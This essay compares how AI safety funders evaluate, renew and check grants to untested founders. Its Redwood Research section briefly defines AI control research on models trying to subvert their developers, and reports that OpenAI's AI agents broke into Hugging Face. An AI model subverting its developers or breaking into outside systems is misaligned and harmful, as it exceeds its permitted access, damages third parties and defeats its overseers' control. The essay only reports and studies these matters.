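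Most applications to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) received ratings from only a few managers. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), one manager said that two or three people usually rated an application, with more rating those that were large or close to the threshold. Another said that applications had overwhelmed the team, so a single manager had evaluated the vast majority of recent grants and the fund's chair had then checked them. For most applicants, then, LTFF worked much like Coefficient Giving, with one investigator and one approver.

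Managers disagreed most about the kinds of applications that untested founders often submit, such as projects that might do great good or great harm, and projects that one manager thought could be enormously valuable and the others thought useless. They also weighed outside endorsements differently when none of them found the idea convincing.

### Individual budgets

Each of Manifund's regrantors can decide alone, so a founder needs only one supporter among them and is more likely to find one than if a single investigator decided. If one evaluator in ten would be enthusiastic about a particular founder, the chance of finding a supporter is 10 percent with one investigator and 47 percent with six regrantors who read the proposal independently.

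The same arithmetic also helps a bad founder who can charm one evaluator in ten. Giving each regrantor a small budget limits the damage from a mistake, but a regrantor with $50,000 can't pay for a team of four. Individual budgets therefore suit the first few months of a project much better than its second year.

### The S-process

SFF's method, the S-process, gives each evaluator a share of a large budget and lets them argue before the money moves. In the 2026 main round it worked as follows:

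1. The founder fills in one application, which also requests a speculation grant. This is an early grant that usually arrives within a month of approval. Charities need charitable status or a fiscal sponsor, and individuals without a sponsor can't get money.
2. Speculators, whom Jaan Tallinn or an SFF adviser has chosen, decide on the speculation grants one by one. An applicant who gets one is guaranteed a place in the round.
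3. Evaluators, called recommenders, skim all the proposals in the round, mark those that interest them, and claim some to investigate.
4. For each applicant they evaluate, recommenders draw a curve that states how much good another dollar would do after the applicant has received a given amount.
5. Recommenders meet to discuss applicants and revise their curves.
6. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each one directs. A program then takes turns on the recommenders' behalf, each time giving a little money to whichever applicant that recommender values most at that point.

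For example, suppose a recommender values the first dollar to an untested founder at 10 points, with the value of each further dollar falling steadily to zero at $200,000. The recommender values the first dollar to an established group at 6 points, falling in the same way to zero at $600,000. If the recommender has $200,000 to direct and nobody else funds either applicant, the founder gets the first $80,000. At that point another dollar is worth 6 points in either place, so the program divides the rest to keep the two values equal. Each applicant ends up with $100,000, and another dollar to either would be worth 5 points.

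If other recommenders have already given the established group all it can use, this recommender's whole $200,000 can go to the founder. Recommenders with unusual tastes can therefore direct a lot of money to little-known applicants, because their colleagues fund the popular ones. A recommender who sees no value in funding the founder can stop this money only by changing the supporter's mind.

That can happen in the meetings. The 2021 round had four, each several hours long, and the software highlighted the applicants on whom recommenders disagreed most. Discussion can also correct a curve that doesn't reflect the recommender's opinion. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by a recommender in the 2026 main round, describes a colleague whose curves at first gave no value to funding any applicant beyond $1.7 million. After the author objected, the colleague raised the limit for some applicants.

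#### Getting into the round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) entry rule may matter more to an untested founder than anything its recommenders do. According to SFF, applications for the 2026 main round were due on April 22, and speculators had until May 6 to approve the speculation grants that guaranteed entry. SFF also reports that over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. That figure leaves out most applicants who didn't get one, because they were never evaluated. SFF doesn't seem to publish how many applicants fail to get one.

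Recommenders can also admit an applicant directly, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says is rare. A commenter familiar with SFF's process wrote under the Lightcone Commons announcement that the application must have met the deadline, and that a recommender who admits an applicant must also evaluate them. The second requirement is sensible because it discourages recommenders from admitting friends and leaving the evaluation to others. But recommenders have little time to look for people outside the round, so a founder who knows none of them can't count on being admitted this way.

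Most applicants who get into an SFF round receive some funding. SFF staff say the 2025 round had about 120 proposals, and SFF's published list has 88 grants, or about 73 percent. Speculators therefore probably reject more untested founders than recommenders do. Each speculator decides alone, and some have made their names or contact details public, so a founder can look for one who understands the work. Reapplying after a rejection is also worthwhile, because SFF changes its recommenders every round.

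#### What the 2025 grants reveal

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) breaks down each grant by source. Six recommenders worked on the main track, three on a freedom track and three on a fairness track. Of the 88 grants, 33 got money from only one track. PIBBSS, which trains AI safety researchers, got $1,002,000 from the freedom track and $12,000 from the main track.

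SFF also ran a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's curves. In 30 of the 33 cases, it added nothing. This is some evidence that averaging would have rejected many applicants whom the S-process funded. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the simulated recommender directed only about a tenth of the money and would have funded applicants further down its list if it had more. Each track also had three or six people, so a grant from one track may have had several supporters.

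Nobody knows how these 30 grants compare with the rest. In 2023 Zhang, who managed grants at LTFF, a rival funder, guessed that SFF's grants varied widely in quality, that some were rather bad, and that SFF didn't have more great successes to make up for them. Zhang admitted to knowing less about SFF than about other funders.

About $9.7 million of the $34.3 million in 2025 was in matching pledges, which recipients can collect only by raising money from other donors. Applicants who accepted this condition got a boost in the calculation. Untested founders usually have few donors to ask, so they should accept the condition only if they can already name some.

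#### Criticism from inside

*SFF is very suboptimal* says the process probably achieves more than half of what a better one would with the same budget. SFF told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but the author found that the required tasks alone took much longer. The author believes they didn't read any application in full because the applications were so long, and says recommenders often relied on AI summaries. A summary is a reasonable reminder of an organization the recommender already knows, but it may be all they read about an unfamiliar applicant.

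Recommenders also lacked information that professional grantmakers have about applicants, and nobody was responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next. Another recommender from the same round agreed with the whole criticism. SFF's staff answered that recommenders divided up the proposals and had to form opinions on only 50 of about 200, and that a shorter form would attract more careless applications. They also cited the $8 million in speculation grants approved in April and May as evidence that SFF makes some grants quickly. The main round takes about five months from deadline to decisions, so a founder whose savings last three months needs a speculation grant even if the main round later funds them.

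### One supporter or one objector

Two invented cases illustrate how the procedures differ. In each, six evaluators score a founder from -5 to +5, and a voting fund approves only if the average is above 2.5.

In the first case, one evaluator has seen the founder do something remarkable and gives +5, while the other five give zero. The average is 0.8, so the fund rejects the application. Three scores of +5 and three zeros would average 2.5, which is not enough, so the founder needs four scores of +5 if the others give zero. A regrantor who felt as strongly as the one enthusiastic evaluator could make the grant alone.

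A zero on LTFF's scale means the money would be wasted, so if the five evaluators who gave zeros know nothing about the founder, they should abstain. The enthusiast's +5 is then the average. Such a founder also has a better chance at a fund with two or three voters than at one with six. One +5 and one zero average 2.5, which is right at the bar, and each further zero lowers the average.

In the second case, five evaluators give +3, and the sixth gives -5 because they know of serious misconduct at the founder's last project. The average is 1.7, so voting stops the grant. If the evaluators had separate budgets, any of the five supporters could fund the founder, possibly without hearing about the misconduct.

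Voting is less reliable here than it looks. If the five supporters had each given +5, the average would have been 3.3, and the fund would have approved a founder whom one of its own evaluators knew to be dangerous. But if five evaluators give +3, a sixth score of zero would block the grant, so an evaluator who is merely bored by the plan can have the same effect as one who knows about misconduct.

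| Procedure | One +5 and five zeros | Five +3s and one -5 |
|---|---|---|
| One investigator with senior approval | Funded only if the enthusiast is the investigator and persuades the approvers | Probably funded, unless the investigator or an approver hears of the misconduct |
| Average score above 2.5 | Rejected (0.8) | Rejected (1.7) |
| Individual budgets | Funded if the enthusiast has enough money | Funded, unless the objector persuades all five |
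| S-process | Funded if the enthusiast ranks the founder high enough | Funded, unless the objector changes the supporters' minds in discussion |

If each proposal goes to one investigator chosen at random, the founder in the first case has a one in six chance of reaching the enthusiast. Funders usually assign proposals by subject, which improves the odds if the enthusiast is an expert in the founder's field.

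Voting mainly protects a fund from one person's mistake, while individual budgets let one evaluator support a good founder whom a group would reject out of ignorance or caution. The S-process is closer to individual budgets, but it adds a discussion where people can object, and the funder can adjust the final amounts or allocate less money through recommenders with poor judgement. Any of these procedures can fund a founder with a history of misconduct if none of the evaluators knows about it, so reference calls still matter.

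A funder doesn't have to treat a lone enthusiast and a lone objector alike, because they may have different kinds of information. It could let one enthusiast make a small grant, and let any evaluator with specific evidence of misconduct pause a grant for two weeks while someone else checks the evidence. A low opinion of the plan wouldn't be grounds for a pause. For a $30,000 grant to one person working alone, the worst likely outcome is wasted money, so the enthusiast should usually get their way. If the founder will employ five people, it makes sense to wait for the check.

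### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in 2026 as a more flexible version of the S-process, for many funders instead of a few. Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join. Each evaluator submits a funding order, the order in which they would give out money if they were the only funder in the round. Funders can write their own orders for applicants, or rank the evaluators and let them choose.

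When several funders want to support the same applicant, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one has $6 million and wants to give a founder up to $100,000, and another has $2 million and wants to give up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, so the larger funder pays $75,000 and the smaller one $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone. The founder gets $150,000, the higher of the two amounts, whereas a vote would have tended towards a compromise.

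Lightcone Commons drops several of SFF's requirements. Applicants don't need a speculation grant to get into a round, and evaluators don't have to attend meetings or look at every application. Platform staff read applications as they come in and give them star ratings, which evaluators can ignore. Letting evaluators choose what to read should help founders with unusual agendas, because a specialist can spend all their time on a few applications in one field. But a founder could be rejected only because no evaluator chose to read their application.

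Nobody can veto a grant. Evaluators can comment on each other's assessments, but they can also restrict who sees their own. An evaluator who knows of misconduct therefore has to decide whom to tell, and cannot stop a funder who doesn't read or believe the comment. Habryka wants people who strongly disagree with each other to be able to use the same platform, and vetoes would make that very difficult. The platform does check recipients for fraud before it sends money.

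Evaluators receive 2 percent of the money that funders direct through them, and the platform charges another 3 percent, with lower rates for large funders. An evaluator who directs $2 million earns $40,000. This is a good way to attract busy experts, but it rewards them for influencing more money, not for judging accurately. It also makes small grants to strangers unattractive. An evaluator who spends ten hours checking an unknown founder who wants $100,000 would earn $2,000, but could earn $20,000 by directing $1 million to a well-known group, perhaps with less work. Evaluators who only wanted money would avoid untested founders, so the system relies on them caring about more than the fee.

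Funders can also give selected people a budget for immediate grants. If a grantor gives a founder $10,000 and the next round awards the founder $50,000, the first $10,000 of that award goes back to the grantor's budget. Habryka encourages funders to refund part of the money when a project narrowly misses out, and to give larger budgets to grantors whose choices turn out well. A grantor's budget runs down if other evaluators keep disagreeing with their choices, which limits how long one person can keep making mistakes. But refunds might also teach grantors to fund whatever they expect the next round to like, and a founder who depends on one evaluator's support would then lose it.

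Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million, well below the later forecast of $45 million. The results are too recent to show how well the new grantees will do. Habryka hopes to move to monthly rounds in 2027, with decisions in two to three weeks.

### Time and acceptance rates

Few funders publish how long they spend on an application, but rough estimates are possible. One LTFF manager thought the fund ran on about 1.5 full-time staff, or 3,000 hours a year. The SFF figures assume that each of the 12 recommenders in 2025 spent 30 hours, the time recommenders were told to expect in 2026. The table also includes ACX Grants, a program run by the writer Scott Alexander, based on Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025).

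| Funder | Evaluators' time | Money directed per hour | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, March 2022 to March 2023 | 3.4 hours per application | $3,000 | 30% of 878 applications |
| SFF, 2025 | 3 hours per proposal in the round | $95,000 | 73% of about 120 proposals in the round |
| Coefficient Giving, new AI grantmaker | Not published | At least $15,000 | Not published |
| Lightcone Commons | At least 40–50 hours per evaluator to start, and 20–30 per round | Not published | Not published |
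| ACX Grants, 2025 | Not published | Not published | 6% of 654 applications |

The acceptance rates aren't comparable, because SFF's leaves out everyone who never got into the round. In late 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund reported accepting 54 percent, but this also left out applications it had rejected at first glance.

SFF's recommenders probably worked far more than 30 hours, but even at three times that, they would have directed about $32,000 an hour, ten times as much as LTFF's managers. That pace may be fine for organizations the recommenders already know, but neither fund could give many strangers the five to ten extra hours that Habryka thought they needed.

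### Can part-time evaluators do the job?

In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving advertised for more AI grantmakers and argued that a shortage of them was leaving millions of dollars unspent. Scott Alexander, an SFF recommender in 2024, asked in the comments how this could be true. SFF hires people for a month or two, some without long experience in AI safety, and they move millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. Alexander argued that if this works, the job is easy and Coefficient Giving should be able to do it, and that if the job is hard, SFF is doing harm and should stop. He named five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million, including METR, Apollo Research and MATS.

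Muehlhauser replied that a good group can lack money even if Coefficient Giving likes it. The group may want other funders, may have found new uses for money since its last grant, or may be waiting for a grantmaker to have time. More money for it may also do some good, but less than Coefficient Giving's other options. He added that he had information that made him pessimistic about some SFF grantees, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time would have funded them. He also said that most of the new staff time on his team would go to strategy and active grantmaking, while almost all of SFF's grants were, as far as he knew, passive.

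Muehlhauser partly disagreed with his former colleague Julian Hazell, who had suggested that grantmakers need about six years of experience. Muehlhauser had hired four people during or soon after their studies, and all of them directed large sums within 18 months. Another commenter observed that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Coefficient Giving can also take on only so many beginners before it needs more experienced managers. So grantmaking seems to be limited more by a shortage of capable people who can work on grants full time, and of people to supervise them, than by a lack of rare expertise.

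Alexander's dilemma leaves out the possibility that some applicants are easy to evaluate and others are hard. The organizations he named already had staff, published work and earlier funders. A well-informed outsider can judge in a few weeks whether such a group would use more money well, so making it wait a year in a queue is odd. Alexander's argument is strong here, and Muehlhauser partly concedes it in his reply about the queue. There is much less evidence about an untested founder, and an evaluator with 200 proposals can't spend ten hours on each stranger. Muehlhauser has the better argument about these founders, although Coefficient Giving has published no comparison showing that its slower process picks better ones.

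Alexander's own program, ACX Grants, has run into the same limit. It rejected 612 applications in 2025 and said one reason was that it couldn't evaluate some ideas deeply enough to feel comfortable supporting them.

One reader suggested that Coefficient Giving tell SFF which of Muehlhauser's reasons applied to each applicant. This would take little effort and would especially help founders, because SFF's recommenders could then distinguish those still waiting in Coefficient Giving's queue from those it had investigated and rejected.

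## Following up, renewing and checking the funder's own judgement

Within a year of receiving a founding grant, a founder has usually hired people, missed a deadline and dealt with an unhappy employee. This gives the funder evidence that no interview could, which it needs to decide on renewal and can also use to check its original judgement of the founder.

### Check-ins and help

A large funder has enough staff to call its grantees every month. Manifund lists 226 AI safety grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025 and puts its staff at the equivalent of 70 full-time people. An hour's call with each grantee every month, plus an hour for preparation and notes, would take about 5,400 hours a year, or roughly three people's time. LTFF couldn't have done this, because it made 263 grants in the year to March 2023. Monthly calls would have taken 6,300 hours, about twice the time its managers had for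 all their work on the fund. A small fund has to choose which grantees to call monthly, and founders who employ people should come first.

Grantmakers also give practical help. Alex Lawsen of Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours that he had done a fair amount of headhunting for grantees, especially for board members. Another grantmaker arranged media training for a researcher whose work was attracting journalists. Help with the board matters most for an untested founder, who may otherwise fill it with friends. A board can dismiss a founder, which a funder can't do. A grantmaker who suggests three candidates and lets the founder choose doesn't need a seat on the board.

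A grantmaker's help makes the evidence about a founder harder to interpret. If the grantmaker found the operations manager and two of the directors, those good hires are little evidence of how well the founder chooses people. The grantmaker should record who found each person.

Founders also have a strong reason to make their news sound good. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that it is hard to trust positive feedback from people who want money, and the same goes for progress reports. Instead of asking how things are going, a grantmaker can learn more from factual questions, such as who has joined or left since the last call, how many months of money remain, and which of last month's plans didn't happen.

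### Signs that a new leader is failing

Each of the usual warning signs also has an innocent explanation, so the grantmaker has to ask further.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Staff leave | An AI company offered them far more money | Ask those who left whether they would recommend the job to a friend |
| Planned hires don't happen | Hiring took longer than anyone expected | How many people got offers, and why did they decline? |
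| The plan keeps changing | An experiment failed, or new models made the work pointless | What result made you drop the old plan? |
| Reports describe activity without results | The work is unfinished or confidential | Can I see the draft, or run the code? |

Suppose each employee has a 15 percent chance of leaving in a given year for ordinary reasons. In a team of five, there is a 56 percent chance that at least one person leaves, but less than a 3 percent chance that three or more do. A funder therefore has little reason to worry about one resignation in a year, but should call everyone who left if there are three.

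Late hires are common too. In one grant write-up, an Open Philanthropy investigator gave only a 60 percent chance that the grantee would hire its support staff within three months and its senior staff within nine. Delay becomes worrying when good candidates repeatedly reach the last stage, meet the founder and then decline.

The fourth sign is the easiest to miss, because a founder can now have an AI model write a fluent progress report in minutes. The grantmaker should ask to see the work itself.

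### Redwood Research

Within two years of starting technical alignment research in 2021, the nonprofit Redwood Research had shown every sign except missed hires. Open Philanthropy first gave it four grants totaling $9.42 million. In August 2022, it added $10.7 million over 18 months, some of which paid for an office that Redwood ran for several AI safety groups.

In March 2023, anonymous critics published a long assessment of Redwood. They reported that around ten people had left and that Redwood had few senior machine learning researchers. They said its research plan had changed several times and much of its work remained unpublished. By their count, Redwood had about 3.5 times the yearly funding of a comparable lab at Berkeley, and they didn't think its output was 3.5 times better. They also passed on private complaints about burnout and abrupt dismissals, which readers couldn't check.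 One of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives sat on Redwood's board, and the critics worried that such ties kept the funder from judging Redwood impartially.

Redwood's chief executive at the time agreed that its output was too low, and blamed this largely on poor organization and weak management. The most important error was growing too quickly, before Redwood was clear about what research it wanted to produce. Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which funded Redwood, had warned about this several times, but Redwood's leaders went ahead because they feared that waiting for more clarity would slow their learning.

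The chief executive disputed other points, including the critics' claim that Redwood hadn't read enough earlier research before its first big project. That project tried to train a language model never to continue a story with someone getting hurt, and it fell well short of that goal. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, objected that the critics' way of judging output would make any ambitious research program look bad in its early years. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but had taken several months to see that its approach wasn't working, which should have taken one or two.

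Two of Redwood's leaders have since criticized some of their decisions more harshly than the critics did. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt regret presenting the results of that first project too favorably. They felt they had to look strong because they were competing with Anthropic for staff. Karnofsky and others complained, and Redwood published a correction. They also think Redwood probably shouldn't have moved into interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, in late 2021. It did so partly because the work seemed to suit Shlegeris's mathematical interests. By late 2022 they had a method for scoring explanations of what a network is doing. Explanations that other researchers had published scored poorly, and they lost confidence in the approach.

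Redwood's next plan came partly from a meeting with Cotra, who worked for its funder. Cotra asked Redwood's staff to spend the last 20 minutes on what they would do if they had to align powerful AI systems right away. Ryan Greenblatt worked on the question for months, and it grew into research on AI control, which means getting useful work from AI models safely even if the models are trying to subvert their developers.

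After the public criticism, Open Philanthropy gave Redwood another $5.3 million. This was half as much as the previous grant, but that grant had also covered the shared office, so it is unclear how much the funder's opinion of Redwood had fallen. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving gave Redwood more than $36 million. According to Stan, OpenAI brought in Redwood in 2026 as one of two outside groups to investigate how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

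OpenAI's choice is better evidence of Redwood's standing than the larger grant, because a funder has reasons to judge its own grants favorably. A funder that stopped supporting Redwood in early 2023 would probably have made an understandable mistake. The clearest good sign at the time was that Redwood had dropped its plans because of results and said so. Its leaders also admitted errors publicly. A grantmaker can't tell from one recovery how often groups in this condition recover, and nobody knows what the first $20 million would have achieved elsewhere. One reader of the criticism, who was glad that Redwood existed, thought Open Philanthropy had passed over academics who were obvious choices.

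### Renewal and refusal

A funder deciding on a renewal should ask whether the next dollar would do more good at this organization than elsewhere, regardless of money already spent. But 18 months of friendly calls make it hard to say no. At Open Philanthropy, the investigator who had recommended a grant usually scored their old predictions about it while writing up the renewal (Prieto 2022, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*). This makes the investigator revisit the original expectations, but the same person also judges whether the grantee met them. A colleague who has never met the founder could read the file and write the case against renewing.

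Refusals often surprise founders. 80,000 Hours heard several stories of grantmakers who had tried to tell a grantee that things were going badly, but the grantee was still shocked when the money stopped. A warning such as "It would be great to see more published work" sounds like encouragement to a founder who has just had an hour of friendly advice. Founders also tend to be optimists. Some refusals have little to do with the founder, because the funder's money or priorities have changed. Good Ventures, for example, stopped funding some of the causes that Open Philanthropy had been supporting.

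The remedy is for the grantmaker to tell the founder early how likely renewal is. Six months before the money runs out, the grantmaker can write, "If I had to decide today, I would put the chance of renewal at 30 percent," and say what would raise it. Open Philanthropy's investigators already made such estimates for internal use, including an 80 percent chance of wanting to renew one grant. A founder who tells staff about a low estimate may lose their best employee, but employees deserve to know that their jobs are at risk.

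A funder that declines to renew can make a final grant so that the staff don't lose their jobs abruptly. Suppose a team of five costs $60,000 a month and has three months of money left when the funder says no. Another $180,000 would give the founder six months, enough to apply to a funder that takes three months to decide and still give employees three months' notice if the answer is no. The funder should allow the money to be spent on severance and require the founder to tell the staff about the refusal within a week, because some founders will keep hoping and say nothing. It also helps if the funder tells others whether the reason was performance or budget.

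### The closing of the Long-Term Future Fund

LTFF was itself an AI safety organization, and its problems were visible three years before it closed. It went from 211 applications and 34 grants in 2020 to 878 applications and 263 grants in the year to March 2023. Its managers mostly worked 3 to 10 hours a week alongside other jobs, and EA Funds, which ran it, had one full-time employee.

On stepping down as chair in 2023, Asya Bergal wrote that the fund wasn't set up for this load and accepted a fair share of the blame. Letting people apply at any time had brought in good projects that other funders never saw, but had also left part-time managers with many separate deadlines. Then FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a large donor to the field, collapsed in late 2022, which brought more applications and made each decision harder. The average wait for an answer was 54 days,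 nearly twice the median, because a few applicants waited a very long time. Bergal considered a full-time chair, a return to fixed rounds, and turning the fund into a set of independent regrantors. But the fund had long struggled to hire managers, since people who could judge technical research usually wanted to do research.

LTFF closed in August 2026, partly because of legal trouble at its parent charity and partly because its managers had other projects, which is much the same weakness Bergal had described. The fund didn't close for lack of donors, and its managers arranged for most of the remaining money to go to existing applicants and similar projects. A founder closing an organization could likewise pass on unfinished work and spare funds.

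### How often funders judged correctly

The best outside check of small AI safety grants is Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), which covers LTFF's rounds of November 2018 and April 2019. LTFF had published its reasons for the grants, including the 21 listed in its *April 2019* (2019). Sempere looked up what the grantees had done in the two or more years since. The search was deliberately quick and mostly covered Google and two online forums. Sempere left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

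| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40 percent, but the table supports a wider range. Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 percent, met or beat expectations, and they received 41 percent of the money. If all six grants with unknown outcomes succeeded, the share of successful grants would be 74 percent. Some probably did, because some of the grants Sempere followed up on seemed to have produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

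Robert Miles got $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made afterwards averaged 107,000, so Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But Sempere noted that view counts don't show whether the videos led anyone to become a researcher or donor. A community center in Moscow got $50,000, which its organizer said kept it running until it could support itself. Sempere rated this grant as successful as expected.

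Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seem to have done significantly better. Selecting for this favors people who can afford to work for free until somebody notices, and Sempere acknowledged that the model has drawbacks. This finding bears most directly on untested founders, but 23 grants are too few for much precision, and few of the grantees founded organizations. Sempere didn't publish most of the individual ratings, partly because a wrong one could hurt a private person.

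#### Open Philanthropy's forecasts

Open Philanthropy checked its judgement by scoring its own predictions. According to its *Internal Forecasts*, it started recording numerical predictions related to its grants in early 2016. By March 2022, Prieto reports, its staff had made 2,850, and investigators had scored 743 of them as true or false. The predictions covered all its causes, including farm animal welfare and vaccines. Some were directly about grantees, such as a 75 percent chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work very good after two years.

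Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). An 80 percent prediction scores 0.04 if it comes true and 0.64 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and always predicting 50 percent gives 0.25.

Open Philanthropy's average Brier score was 0.217. Its probabilities mostly matched how often events happened. For example, events its staff thought 60 percent likely happened about 60 percent of the time. The exception was predictions above 90 percent, of which only slightly more than half came true, though there were just eight. The larger weakness was that the forecasts didn't separate likely events from unlikely ones very well. They were about as informative as sorting events into two groups, one where 69 percent happen and one where 31 percent do. This is useful, but modest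 for people who had investigated each grant. Prieto explains that investigators usually spent seconds or minutes on a forecast. Long-range predictions did no worse than short-range ones, perhaps because staff made long-range predictions only when the question looked manageable.

The true accuracy may be lower. Investigators usually scored their own predictions and might have read ambiguous results in their own favor. Another 487 predictions were overdue, mostly because the grants were still active. An investigator who wants a grant approved also has a reason to put its chance of success at 90 percent instead of 70.

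GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports a similar exercise in global health. Of 660 predictions from 2021 to 2023, 198 had results. Events that staff thought likely happened slightly less often than predicted, and unlikely ones slightly more often. GiveWell also found that its staff and grantees were often too optimistic about timelines. It couldn't score some predictions on time because they depended on an analysis it hadn't finished. A funder that predicts "our estimate of this group's impact will be high" can have the same problem if nobody makes the estimate.

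#### What these reviews cannot see

None of these reviews covers the people whom funders refused. LTFF turned down 615 applications in the year to March 2023. Some of those applicants found money elsewhere, and a funder can look them up two years later. But if a refused founder gave up, the funder has no organization to examine and can't learn whether the founder would have built a good one.

A lottery among applicants close to the bar would properly test whether funding helps, since the funder could compare those who won with those who lost. Reliably detecting an increase in the success rate from 30 to 40 percent would take about 350 people in each group. No funder makes that many founding grants, although several funders together could try it with small stipends.

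Reviewers can also mistake a funder's persistence for a grantee's success. An organization may still be operating after five years because one donor keeps renewing its grant. If that donor had predicted an 80 percent chance of wanting to renew, it would score the prediction as correct, although its own opinion decided the result. Better measures depend on what people outside the funder do, such as whether an AI company acted on the group's findings.

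### A record that can be scored

A funder could learn much more about how well it judges founders by spending half an hour making predictions before each decision. In the invented example below, a founder gets $1 million in January 2027 for an 18-month project to test AI models for dangerous abilities. The last column gives the result.

| Prediction | Chance | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
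| Two full-time researchers have started work | 60% | June 30, 2027 | No, the second started in August |
| An outside expert can run the group's first test | 70% | December 31, 2027 | Yes |
| Most employees, asked privately, would work for the founder again | 65% | December 31, 2027 | No |
| At least three of the first four employees are still there | 75% | June 30, 2028 | Yes |
| An AI company or government body has changed a decision because of the tests | 15% | June 30, 2028 | No |
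| The founder still leads the group | 85% | June 30, 2028 | Yes |

The average Brier score of 0.16 looks good, but the two largest misses concern hiring and how the founder treats people, so the grantmaker was too optimistic about the founder's management and roughly right about the research. A single score for the whole grant would not show this difference.

Every evaluator should write down their own numerical forecasts before discussing them. A lone enthusiast or objector then builds up a track record, and colleagues can eventually judge how much weight to give their opinions. Someone who had no part in the grant should decide whether each forecast came true, using a staff list or private calls instead of the founder's report. For applicants it narrowly rejected, the funder can at least predict whether they will start the organization anyway within a year, and then check.

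A forecaster as good as Open Philanthropy's staff would need about 95 independent predictions before a score better than 0.25 was unlikely to be luck. At six predictions per grant, that is 16 grants, and probably more, because one bad founder can make several predictions wrong at once. A busy grantmaker might make that many grants in a year or two. Funders could reach that number of predictions sooner by asking the same few questions about hiring and staff turnover and pooling the answers without names.

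The founder should know that the record exists and which events it covers, but not the probabilities, because a founder who knew them might try to beat them, the way founders game milestones.
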